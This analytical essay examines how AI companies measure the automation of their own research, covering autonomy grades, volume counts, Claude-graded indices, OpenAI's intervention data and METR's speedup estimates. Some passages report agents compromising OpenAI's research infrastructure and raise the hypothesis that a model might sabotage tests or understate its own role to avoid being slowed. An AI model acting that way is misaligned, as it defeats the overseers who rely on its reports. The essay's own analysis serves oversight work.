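Time-saved weights would give a speed-up of 3, although the engineer produces only 2.24 times as much value. The gap can be arbitrarily large for tasks that people hardly ever did before AI. One of the two authors started building personal apps only when Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app might have taken months by hand, but the author had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much compared with the effort.

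A company could limit this inflation by also calculating the speed-up for a fixed set of tasks, based on how its staff spent their time before they had agents. Under Cunningham and Whitfill's assumptions, that figure would be too low and the figure for current work too high, so publishing both would show the range. The tasks would have to be specific. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that Claude's chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%, applying the fivefold speed-up from people's conversations with Claude to the whole of each broad O\*NET task. METR objects that people probably turn to Claude for the parts of a task where it helps most. For example, translating one paragraph might be five times faster, but that doesn't mean all of a translator's work is.

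A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls both current work acceleration and the fraction of work done by AI "relatively useless", because having AI changes what work a company does. This is a strong objection to using either figure to measure acceleration, but a weaker one for automation, since dashboards built by AI are automated work whether or not anyone needed them. Still, a reported rise in research automation would be misleading if it came mostly from dashboards. A company could ask staff how much of the work in a sample of their AI-assisted tasks they would have done without AI, and publish the results.

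Another option is to ask staff about value directly. In METR's survey, the median estimates were that AI had made participants' work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expects people would usually give higher figures for speed.

### Where review depth belongs

A company could include review depth by multiplying each autonomy weight by a second factor, such as 1 for unreviewed work and 0.5 for thoroughly reviewed work. An agent's independent work with a weight of 0.9 would then count as 0.45 if two engineers read every line. A script that a researcher dictated to a chatbot step by step, with a weight of 0.5, would still count as 0.5 if nobody read the code, so it would rank as more autonomous than the agent's work. A smaller reduction for review would reverse the order, but the company would have no measurement to base the choice on.

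The second factor would also count some review twice, because time-saved weights already include review in h, and Epoch AI's criteria mention review or approval at AL2 and AL4. Multiplication makes sense when all the factors contribute to one quantity. For example, Anthropic estimates how much of an occupation Claude can perform by weighting the tasks it covers by their importance to the job and by Claude's success rate. Direction and review are less suited to multiplication. If people gave agents more freedom but checked their work more carefully, the product could stay the same even though the way they worked had changed.

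Separate columns for review avoid these problems. This invented table divides up the 100,000 lines from the earlier example, after the move to agents.

| Way of working | Human review with comments | Human approval without comment | No human review | Total lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chat | 15,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Agent | 12,000 | 30,000 | 18,000 | 60,000 |
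| All | 33,000 | 45,000 | 22,000 | 100,000 |

Agents wrote 18% of the code without any human review before it took effect. Outsiders couldn't calculate this from the totals alone, because if agents wrote 60% of the code and nobody reviewed 22%, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 22% of the code. Anthropic publishes automation and oversight as separate measurements, which is better than multiplying them but still doesn't show the overlap. A company could also add the rate of known faults to each cell.

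### One number or the whole distribution

Publishing the amount of work at each level lets readers apply their own weights. It also reveals differences between companies with the same average. All of one company's work might have a weight of 0.5, while half of another's has a weight of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both average 0.5, but only the second company has agents doing half its work almost alone, which a government watching for automated research would want to know.

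The distribution is enough to calculate any weighted average based on the levels. Each unit of work gets the weight of the lowest level, plus the increase in weight at each higher level it reaches. Take the earlier example after the move to agents, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. All the code gets 0.2, the 90% from chat and agents gets another 0.3, and the 60% from agents gets a further 0.4. The average is 0.2 + (0.9 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.71, the same as before.

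The argument for a single number is practical. A table covering six automation levels, six phases of research and three degrees of review would have 108 cells. Few people would follow them all from quarter to quarter, and a company could draw attention to whichever looked best. Epoch AI's three authors hope that an improved version of their ratings could produce a metric that forecasters can extrapolate. That would also require reducing the table to one or a few trends.

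The best compromise is for the company to publish the whole distribution along with one headline figure that it chooses in advance and doesn't change. The share of work at AL4 or above is a better headline than a weighted average, because it requires judging only one boundary and makes no assumptions about the distances between levels. The company should measure work in human-equivalent time, publish its estimation method, and separately show the work that nobody would have done without AI. If 30% of the work is clearly at AL4 or above and another 12% could be either AL3 or AL4, the headline should be 30 to 42%.

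## How AI companies have graded their own research work

Anthropic publishes a headline figure much like this one. In September 2026 it reported the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, which means work at AL4 on Epoch AI's scale. OpenAI instead reports what its researchers' agents work on, how often they succeed and how often people intervene. The ZGCM Team asked the people who built its model to grade the agents that helped them. All three graded their own work, and Anthropic and OpenAI used AI systems to do it.

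### How Anthropic built its automation index

Anthropic's earlier figures came from an August 2025 survey of its employees, who reported that they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. The 60% is weak evidence of delegation because it includes both looking up a single error message and handing over a whole job.

The September 2026 index relies on records of the work instead. IT之家 describes how Anthropic put it together:

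1. The company sampled internal work records, messages on the chat service Slack and other documents from July 2026, and drew about 15,000 model development tasks from them.
2. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 nodes, in which broad kinds of work branch into narrower ones. The 378 most specific nodes are at the ends of the branches.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much of the work AI does.
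4. Separate Claude graders assigned the automation levels.

A tree built from records has an advantage over Epoch AI's list because it reflects what people at the company spent July doing. It is also about six times as detailed. The sample averaged around 40 tasks for each of the 378 specific nodes, so the graders had several examples of most kinds of work if the tasks were spread at all evenly.

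Anthropic had a practical reason to use a model for this grading. Pistillo and colleagues quote its estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August. People could investigate a sample of that work, but the company would need a large staff to regrade hundreds of kinds of task by hand every few months.

### What the index found

| Level in August 2026 | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
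|---|---|
| AL5, autonomous | 0% |
| AL4, leads | About 26% |
| AL3, collaborates | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than 10% |

Anthropic reports that the share at AL3 or above is over 90%, and the last two rows are calculated from that figure by subtraction. In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

Nearly two thirds of the work was therefore at AL3, just below the cutoff for the headline figure. A lenient grader who moved one in five AL3 tasks up a level would raise that figure from 26% to about 39%, and a strict grader who moved one in five AL4 tasks down would lower it to about 21%. Errors of this size are plausible because close direction is hard to tell from occasional correction. But they are much too small to explain the rise from under 1%, unless the grading changed between the two months.

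The share at AL5 may be zero because Claude could not work at that level, or only because Anthropic's rules required approval. In the second case, the share could jump when Anthropic drops some of those rules, even if Claude stays the same.

People have already used the index to forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

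The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% in about February 2027 and 100% a year later. A logistic (S-shaped) curve, a common choice for a share that starts near zero and levels off near 100%, passes through the same two points but reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by about February 2027. Neither curve predicts full automation, because that depends on the share at AL5, which is still zero and so has no trend to extend.

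At AL4, a person still approves the results, so an AI can lead a quarter of the work without deciding whether to release anything. Pistillo and colleagues therefore read too much into the rise to 26% in the share of work Claude leads when they say in their summary that companies are increasingly handing over "important high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment decisions". They are more careful in the body of the report, where they describe decision-making as the least advanced part of the handover and note that people still control the decisions with the most serious consequences.

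### A share of what?

Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) and IT之家 both describe the 26% as a share of work, which could mean a share of the kinds of task, of the individual tasks or of the time they take. These shares can differ widely. In an invented example, a company restarts 300 stalled training jobs in a month, which would take a person 20 minutes each, and makes three choices about the design of a new model, which take 120 hours each. If AI leads all the restarts and people lead all the design choices, AI leads half the kinds of task, 99% of the individual tasks, and work that makes up about 22% of the time.

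| What counts | AI-led | Total | Share led by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Individual tasks | 300 | 303 | 99% |
| Human-equivalent hours | 100 | 460 | 22% |

If the index counts each kind of task equally, 26% is about 98 of the 378 kinds. Those 98 could take up most of the staff's time or very little of it, so the figure doesn't mean a quarter of working hours.

Sampling from written records can also over-represent agents' work, because agents leave a record of nearly everything they do, while two researchers who settle a question at a whiteboard may leave none. The index would then miss some of the work people do without AI, and the 26% would be somewhat too high.

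### A task list from July

A list of tasks drawn up in July 2026 reflects the work done that month better than the work done in any other. By then, some jobs took so little effort with agents that staff did them routinely, although they would have skipped them in February. In a simplified example, staff do 100 kinds of task in both February and August, and AI leads one of them in February and 20 in August. By August, staff have also taken up ten new kinds of task, all led by AI. The August share is 20% on the February list but 27% (30 out of 110) on a list that includes the new tasks. Both lists show rapid growth, but more than a quarter of the growth on the later list comes from work that nobody did in February.

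The list will also become less accurate over time. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly, according to Reuters. If it keeps the July list, it will miss new kinds of work, including managing agents, which has been growing quickly. If it draws up a new list each time, some of the change between reports will come from the list. Statistical offices have the same problem with the basket of goods used to measure inflation. One remedy is to measure the same month with both the old list and the new one, which shows how much of a jump is due to the switch.

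Anthropic expects its index to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow frontier development. A fall in the index could therefore mean that the company had restricted its agents, not that the agents had become less capable.

### What an average can hide

A company-wide share doesn't show whether AI-led tasks are spread across a company's research or concentrated in a few projects. Two companies could each have 20 equal-sized lines of research and 25% of their work at AL4. At the first, AI leads a quarter of the tasks in every line, so people are closely involved at several points in each project. At the second, AI leads every task in five lines and none in the other 15. In those five, agents design the experiments, write and run the code, and analyse the results, while people only set a goal and approve the results.

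Both companies would have the same index, but the second is much closer to automated research, at least in those five lines. An error there could pass through several stages before a person looked closely at anything.

Pistillo and colleagues cite a project at Anthropic in which agents designed every experiment and, in the company's words, "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". A single project like that would hardly change an average over 378 kinds of task. Anthropic could make such projects visible by grading a sample of whole projects as well as tasks, and reporting how many had AI in the lead at every stage.

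Giving each kind of task a single average grade also hides variation within it. For example, an agent might run most tests unattended while engineers closely direct the difficult ones, which may be the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Claude as its own grader

Using one Claude instance to investigate and another to grade is better than using one for both, because the grader has not already formed an interpretation. But the grader is not independent, because the two instances probably have similar blind spots and the grader relies on what the investigator found. If the investigator misses a meeting in which a researcher said what the agents should try next, the grader will give the agents too much credit.

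The grades could be biased in either direction. Records contain far more about what agents did than about what people were thinking, which would raise the grades. But in Anthropic's earlier study of customers' agents, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, and the same mistake here would lower the grades.

Anthropic also has mixed interests, since a high figure could impress investors and a low one could reassure regulators. Pistillo and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that agents with goals their developers didn't intend could sabotage tests of later models. If governments ever use automation grades to decide when to slow AI development, such an agent would have a reason to understate its own role. There is no evidence that Claude has done this, but the possibility is a reason not to make a model the only grader of its own work.

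The company could check Claude's grades with modest effort, for instance by drawing 200 tasks at random and having the staff who worked on them assign levels without seeing Claude's. If they agreed with Claude on 85%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. Two people should grade each task, because 85% agreement with Claude means little unless the company also knows how often people agree with each other. The company should also check the direction of the disagreements, because disagreements that all go one way would shift the headline figure, while random ones might largely cancel out.

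Staff can misjudge this too, since Anthropic's randomised trial suggests that people can mistake an agent's choices for their own. People may therefore have been only nominally in charge of some of the 64% or more of work at AL3. Graders from outside the company would have less of a stake in the answer but would know less about how the work was done.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measures like the index. METR's recent work at the company is the nearest precedent, although METR was studying acceleration. Anthropic gave METR wide access to internal data and staff, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said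 the details could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions, so the public got an independent opinion but could check only part of the reasoning.

Even that is useful, because an outsider may read the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 leaves at least as much room for judgement as that threshold.

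### OpenAI's agents, sorted by task

In its September 2026 report, OpenAI started from what agents produce rather than from a list of the company's work. It sorted the tokens generated by its researchers' coding agents into Epoch AI's categories. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and the monitoring of training and test runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the agents' output.

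Token counts show where agents are active, but not how much of the work they have taken over. If tokens for monitoring runs had tripled, people might have stopped watching the runs, or they might be watching as closely as before while agents watch too. Tokens are also a poor unit for comparing categories, because an agent that monitors a run overnight may write thousands of words, while a decision to abandon a line of research can be stated in one sentence. Planning would probably account for a small share of tokens even if agents did all of it, so its low share is weak evidence that people still do the planning. OpenAI's direct statement that people set its research priorities is better evidence.

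OpenAI also looked for changes in how researchers get help from each other. Several teams held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that took on those requests. This evidence has the advantage of not depending on a model's judgement, but it shows agents replacing colleagues as a source of help, which isn't the same as delegating work to them. A researcher who asks an agent ten questions about a bug and then fixes it by hand no longer needs the office hours, but the work is still assisted rather than delegated.

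### Success and intervention

OpenAI's data on individual tasks come closer to measuring delegation. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July in several groups. The grouping matters because researchers were also handing over longer tasks, which could have lowered the overall success rate even if agents improved at every length.

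For tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes involved at least one intervention, so agents completed fewer than half of these tasks successfully without help, whatever their overall success rate. If they succeeded at 70%, the share they completed alone would be below 35%. That share would be a better headline measure than the success rate or the intervention rate, because a company can raise its success rate by having people help more failing agents and lower its intervention rate by letting them fail.

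Three features of the data affect what they show about AI research as a whole:

- OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. An agent that repairs a broken script either gets it running or doesn't, but it may take months to find out whether an idea for an experiment was any good. The results probably say more about engineering than about research judgement.
- Researchers choose what to delegate. As they learn what agents are good at, success rates can rise within a group even if the agents don't improve.
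- The count of interventions doesn't separate trivial corrections from major ones, and many of the successful tasks with one intervention could still be AL4.

In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Frequent interventions fit this definition because it includes human direction. But the intervention figure covers tasks of up to eight hours, so it is not evidence about longer tasks.

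New safety rules may make later editions of these figures harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. In August, it limited its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed, and about 85% of that computing power went to other models instead. If such a change also forces researchers to give their coding tasks to weaker agents, they will intervene more often even though the best model is as capable as before.

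### The ZGCM Team's ratings by its own contributors

The ZGCM Team is far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, and its model has only about 7 billion parameters. The team's agents worked from a shared collection of tested scripts, procedures and notes on past bugs, and researchers directed them at every stage from preparing data to deployment. Nine core contributors then rated the agents' autonomy higher in running experiments, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, where people still supplied most of the judgement and direction.

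An example from *ZGCM-1* illustrates the difference between running an experiment and deciding what to do with its results. The team compared several designs for how the model should draw on earlier text. One design had the lowest error, 1.92 on the team's measure, but the team chose another that had an error of 1.93 and ran slightly faster. Agents can set up, run and tabulate such a comparison with little help, but whether the extra speed is worth the extra error depends on what the model is for and how much computing power the team has.

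Asking contributors is valuable because they know about conversations and decisions that no log contains. But they were judging, from memory, a workflow they had built themselves, and nine people are too few for precise averages. Their wide disagreement over evaluation is still informative. The paper's abstract describes swarms of agents that "autonomously manage" tasks including rapid diagnostic evaluation, so someone who read only the abstract would expect much closer grades.

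### Can the figures be compared?

| | Unit | Grader | Scale | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tasks from July 2026 records, sorted into a tree | Claude | Epoch AI's AL0 to AL5 | About 26% at AL4, none at AL5 | Claude grades its own role |
| OpenAI, agent output | Tokens | A classification by Epoch AI's categories | None | All categories growing, little planning | No record of who directed the work |
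| OpenAI, agent tasks | Tasks given to agents, grouped by length | An AI classifier | Success and number of interventions | Over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed an intervention | Leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes |
| *ZGCM-1* | Kinds of work | Nine contributors | The team's L1 to L5 | Higher for operations, lower for design | Few raters, judging their own project |

Readers can't use these figures to rank the organisations, because Anthropic's figure includes work that people do without agents, while OpenAI's success and intervention rates cover only tasks that researchers gave to agents. A hypothetical company with 100 tasks of four to eight hours could match both. Its staff do 35 of the tasks with little help from AI and give the other 65 to agents, which succeed at 50. Nobody intervenes in 22 of those successes, someone makes a single correction in four, and an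 engineer repeatedly redirects the agent in 24.

The 22 and the four are at AL4, so AI leads 26% of the company's work, the same share as at Anthropic. Interventions occurred in 28 of the 50 successes, or 56%, which fits OpenAI's "over half". A reader who saw the 26% attributed to one company and the 56% to another might conclude that the first company was well ahead.

Companies also differ in whether they publish grades or only volumes. Google's best-known figure, the share of its code that AI writes, is a volume, so it can't be compared with any of the results in the table. Pistillo and colleagues propose a common standard for such reports. A fair comparison between two companies would require the same task list and the same rules for counting interventions, and ideally the same outside graders assessing a sample from each.

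OpenAI's and the ZGCM Team's results are easier to compare by kind of work than by total. At both, agents have taken on a lot of monitoring and troubleshooting, while people still choose the direction. The ZGCM Team's contributors based their view on experience and OpenAI's came partly from logs, so a flaw in one method is unlikely to explain the agreement. The pattern also suggests that the next large change would be agents choosing research directions. The totals might then rise by only a few points, because such choices are a small part of the work by almost any count.

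## Whether autonomy-weighted measures track research automation better than volume

An autonomy-weighted measure takes far more effort to produce than a count of lines, so it should be clearly better at following research automation. Three tests can show whether it is:

- It keeps moving after volume figures approach their ceiling.
- It agrees with independent evidence, such as what outside evaluators find.
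- It stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as agents writing longer code for the same job.

A measure may pass these tests for research automation but fail them for research acceleration, because AI can speed up research without doing much of it alone. Anthropic is the best test case because it has published both volumes and autonomy grades, and METR has assessed how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated.

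### Code share and AI-led work during 2026

| Anthropic's figure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | Over 80% (May) | Over 90% (September) |
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter) | Over 45 times (third quarter) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% (February) | About 26% (August) |

In May, the code share had less than 20 points left to rise, and by September it had less than 10. The AI-led share rose by about 25 points in six months and could still rise by another 74.

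Converting the code share into a ratio of AI-written to other lines would remove the ceiling, but it would also magnify small errors. If Claude writes 95% of the code but Anthropic's records show 92%, the ratio drops from 19 to 11.5. The same three-point error in an AI-led share of 26% would lower the ratio of AI-led to other work only from 0.35 to 0.30. Anthropic's records do miss some of Claude's lines, so the ratio would be least reliable when Claude's share is close to 100%, which is also when the ceiling makes the ratio most necessary.

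The AI-led share has room to rise because of where its cutoff is, but autonomy grades can saturate too. On IT之家's figures, a cutoff at AL3 would put the share about as close to its ceiling as the code share. The advantage of a graded scale is that the cutoff can be raised, so once Claude leads nearly everything, Anthropic can report the share at AL5.

Some measures of volume have no ceiling either. Code per engineer is still climbing steeply, but it also rises for reasons unrelated to automation. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, using records of their AI use. According to LeadDev, agents raised the number of lines these developers wrote by 741% but raised pull requests (proposed code changes) by only 65%, so each pull request had about five times as many lines. A company could therefore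 report that AI had multiplied its engineers' output by about eight if it counted lines, or raised it by about two thirds if it counted pull requests.

Anthropic's index counts tasks, so longer code wouldn't affect it, although a new task list or a different grading model might. Longer code would inflate an autonomy-weighted total measured in lines, just as it inflates raw volume.

The independent evidence also fits the grades better. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that researchers described "signs of life". One would expect this if no work were at AL5 and AI had recently begun to lead some of it. A code share of over 90% is consistent with METR's finding, but a reader who had only that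 figure would probably have expected a quite different result.

Other Anthropic data suggest the same conclusion. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Its judgement seems to have improved more slowly. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% for the best in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Claude also judged the results in both studies, so they are weak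 support for an index that Claude graded.

The autonomy grades therefore seem to track automation better than volume does, but a few months at one company are weak evidence. The index has only two published points. Almost every measure of AI use at Anthropic rose in 2026, so nearly any two of them would seem correlated. A convincing test needs a period when volume and autonomy moved in different directions, and Anthropic's figures don't include one.

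### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, after eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The public part of its case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

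Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. METR's overall judgement that anything from 1.3 to 3 would be unsurprising seems about right for data like these.

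METR's judgement also depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Brinsa also compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the speedup had already passed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

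METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. If progress is now twice as fast, AI would account for 80 percentage points of the 100% increase. Since AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, much of its effect probably came from helping researchers.

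The timing fits that account. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's work in February 2026, four months into the faster period. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the speedup in late 2025, so AI may have contributed little at first. But by March, Anthropic's researchers were reporting large gains from AI.

### The March survey and its critics

In Anthropic's March poll, the median estimate was that output with Claude Mythos Preview was four times what it would be with no AI models, on the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway. This condition should exclude dashboards and other work that nobody would have done by hand, but respondents may have found it hard to separate out that work.

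Redwood Research objected that outsiders couldn't tell what "four times" meant, because Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey's wording or how long people spent answering it. It could mean that AI helps as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, which Redwood calls serial labour acceleration. It could also mean that people's current tasks would take four times as long without AI. This is a much weaker claim, because people now choose tasks that suit AI.

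Redwood's own low-confidence guess was a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering. If the post's author had believed the figure of four instead, their median estimate of the time until AI could automate coding would have fallen from four years to about 1.3 years.

METR (2026) had similar complaints about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR's previous research also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. These are good reasons not to rely on the median of four, but they don't show that it is too high.

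Later evidence suggests Redwood was too cautious about the year as a whole. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate is well above that. But Anthropic had stronger models by the autumn, so the guess of 1.55 could still have been right in the spring.

The staff's figure and Redwood's differ widely, but either would be a substantial speedup. Claude had led under 1% of the company's work in February, so someone who tracked only the AI-led share would have missed nearly all of that speedup.

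### Speed without delegation

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a company's research would take people 100 hours without AI.

| What AI does | Share delegated | Human hours left | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the human time on every task | 0% | 50 | 2.0 |
| Does 26% of the work alone and doesn't help with the rest | 26% | 74 | 1.35 |
| Does 26% of the work alone and halves the human time on the rest | 26% | 37 | 2.7 |

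AI that halves the time on every task doubles the speed of labour, even if nobody delegates any work. Fully delegating 26% of the work speeds up labour by a factor of only 1/0.74, or about 1.35. A company would have to delegate half of its work to match the gain from assistance.

Even 1.35 overstates the speedup for work at AL4, because people must still supervise and approve it. If that takes a tenth of the time the delegated work originally took, 76.6 hours remain and the speedup is 1.31.

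This is a serious objection to using a delegated share as a measure of acceleration. Weighting by time saved avoids it, because it would give 0.5 to the company with no delegation and 0.26 to the one that delegated a quarter of its work and got no other help. But a government using these weights to look for automated research would see the higher figure at the company where people still direct all the work. No single set of weights can rank these two companies correctly for both purposes, so companies should report delegation and human time saved separately.

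### Bottlenecks in research

These numbers follow from Amdahl's law, which has a simple formula:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, s is the speedup of that part, and S is the overall speedup. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast, the overall speedup is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 5.3.

The part of the work that AI doesn't speed up can also grow. Suppose a job takes eight hours of coding and two hours of review. An agent that takes over all the coding leaves two hours of human work, a speedup of 5. If the agent's code is three times as long and someone still reads every line, review takes six hours. The speedup then falls to 1.7, even though the agent is just as autonomous and produces more code.

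Review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and not only for code. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

Researchers' time is also only one input to AI progress. They need computing power to test their ideas, and companies improve models partly by training them with more compute. Redwood Research uses a simple model to estimate how much this matters:

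research progress = (labour speed)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

If labour becomes four times as fast and compute for experiments stays the same, research progress is about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this kind of research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). The exponents are uncertain. Redwood considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give an overall speedup of 1.3 to 2.1 for the same fourfold gain. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that engineering that is 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast.

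Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. For better methods alone to double the overall pace, they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Cotra assumes labour and compute for experiments are equally important, so labour speed has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they move faster, so keeping up the new pace takes an even larger increase. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

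Delegating 26% of the work could explain only a small part of such a gain. If 26% is a share of working time and people spend no time on that part, they must do the other 74% about three times as fast for labour to be four times as fast overall, and more than seven times as fast for it to be ten times as fast. Cotra's model is very simple, and some of the acceleration may have other causes. Still, on any of these estimates, most of the gain in labour speed comes from work that people continue to direct.

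### Autocomplete, agents and finished software

The GitHub study allows a comparison between generations of tools. Demirer and colleagues matched developers who adopted a tool with similar developers and tracked their commits over time.

| Tools in use | Cumulative rise in commits | Added by the newest tools |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% | 40% |
| Autocomplete and interactive agents | 140% | 71% |
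| All of these and autonomous agents | 180% | 17% |

The last column compares each total with the one before it. The increase from 1.4 to 2.4 times the original number of commits is a rise of 71%, and the increase from 2.4 to 2.8 is a rise of 17%. The largest gain came when developers started working with interactive agents, and the most autonomous tools added the least. This may be partly because autonomous agents put more work into each commit, but the results give little support to the idea that output rises in step with autonomy.

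The gains also shrank as work got closer to users. The 180% rise in commits came with 50% more projects and only 30% more software releases. LeadDev puts the rise in releases at 20%, but MIT Sloan and the paper's abstract give 30%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* attributes the pattern to weak links, which are necessary steps that people still have to do and can't do much faster. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30% if coding had originally taken about 36% of the time behind each release and the other steps had taken 64%.

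The figures for projects and releases combine all three generations of tools, so they don't show whether developers with autonomous agents release more software than those with only autocomplete, which would be the most relevant comparison here.

Most of these developers are presumably not AI researchers, and a software release is not a research result. The study is still a reason not to measure acceleration at the stage where AI helps most. A count of finished projects also measures volume rather than autonomy, but it would track acceleration much better than a count of lines of code. For an AI company, the nearest equivalents to finished projects might be completed experiments that changed a decision, or improvements that made it into the next model.

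### The case for plain volume

Volume is easy to measure and hard to dispute. A script can count merged lines every night, and an auditor who runs it on the same codebase will get the same count. The count doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about whether two corrections in six hours amount to close direction.

Volume also has a longer record than the index. Anthropic's figures for code per engineer go back to 2021. They were flat for four years, began to rise in 2025 when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose more steeply in 2026 when models began to work alone for longer. The index has only two points, too few to show whether its trend also changes when people start using AI differently.

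That is the best evidence for volume as a rough sign of automation, and it would be a mistake to stop publishing volume figures. But Anthropic matched the changes to their causes after the fact, and no one could have told from the count alone which kind of change had taken place. An auditor can confirm how many lines engineers merged without learning whether anyone directed the work.

People also dispute volumes when companies don't define them clearly, as with Anthropic's jump from 8 to over 45 times in code per engineer. Measuring volume instead of grading tasks also saves only a modest amount of time. If two people each spent 15 minutes checking the grade of each of 200 tasks, it would take 100 hours, which a large AI company could easily spare every quarter. Volume is most useful as a check on the grades. If the AI-led share doubled while the logs showed no change in how people used agents,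 the graders had probably become more lenient.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful data would come from individual teams, because they use agents to very different degrees. A company could publish monthly figures for 50 teams over two years, including code per engineer, the share of work at AL4 or above, and the hours people spent on each finished project. People who don't know the volume figures should grade the work, and the task list should stay the same throughout. Similar data from several companies would show whether the results depend on how one company works.

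Human hours per project would test how well each measure tracks the labour speedup, but not how well it tracks automation, because good assistance also reduces hours. Holidays could provide an easy test of automation. When most of a team is away for a week, assisted work stops, AI-led work continues until it needs an approval, and autonomous work carries on. If the teams with the highest autonomy grades kept the most research going, the grades would be measuring real differences in automation. If code per engineer predicted how much research continued just as well, the extra work of grading would be hard to justify.

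Sudden restrictions on agents would be informative for the same reason. When OpenAI limited its Astra model to more secure environments in August, some teams may have lost more help than others. A company in that position could compare how much human time each team's tasks took before and after the change.

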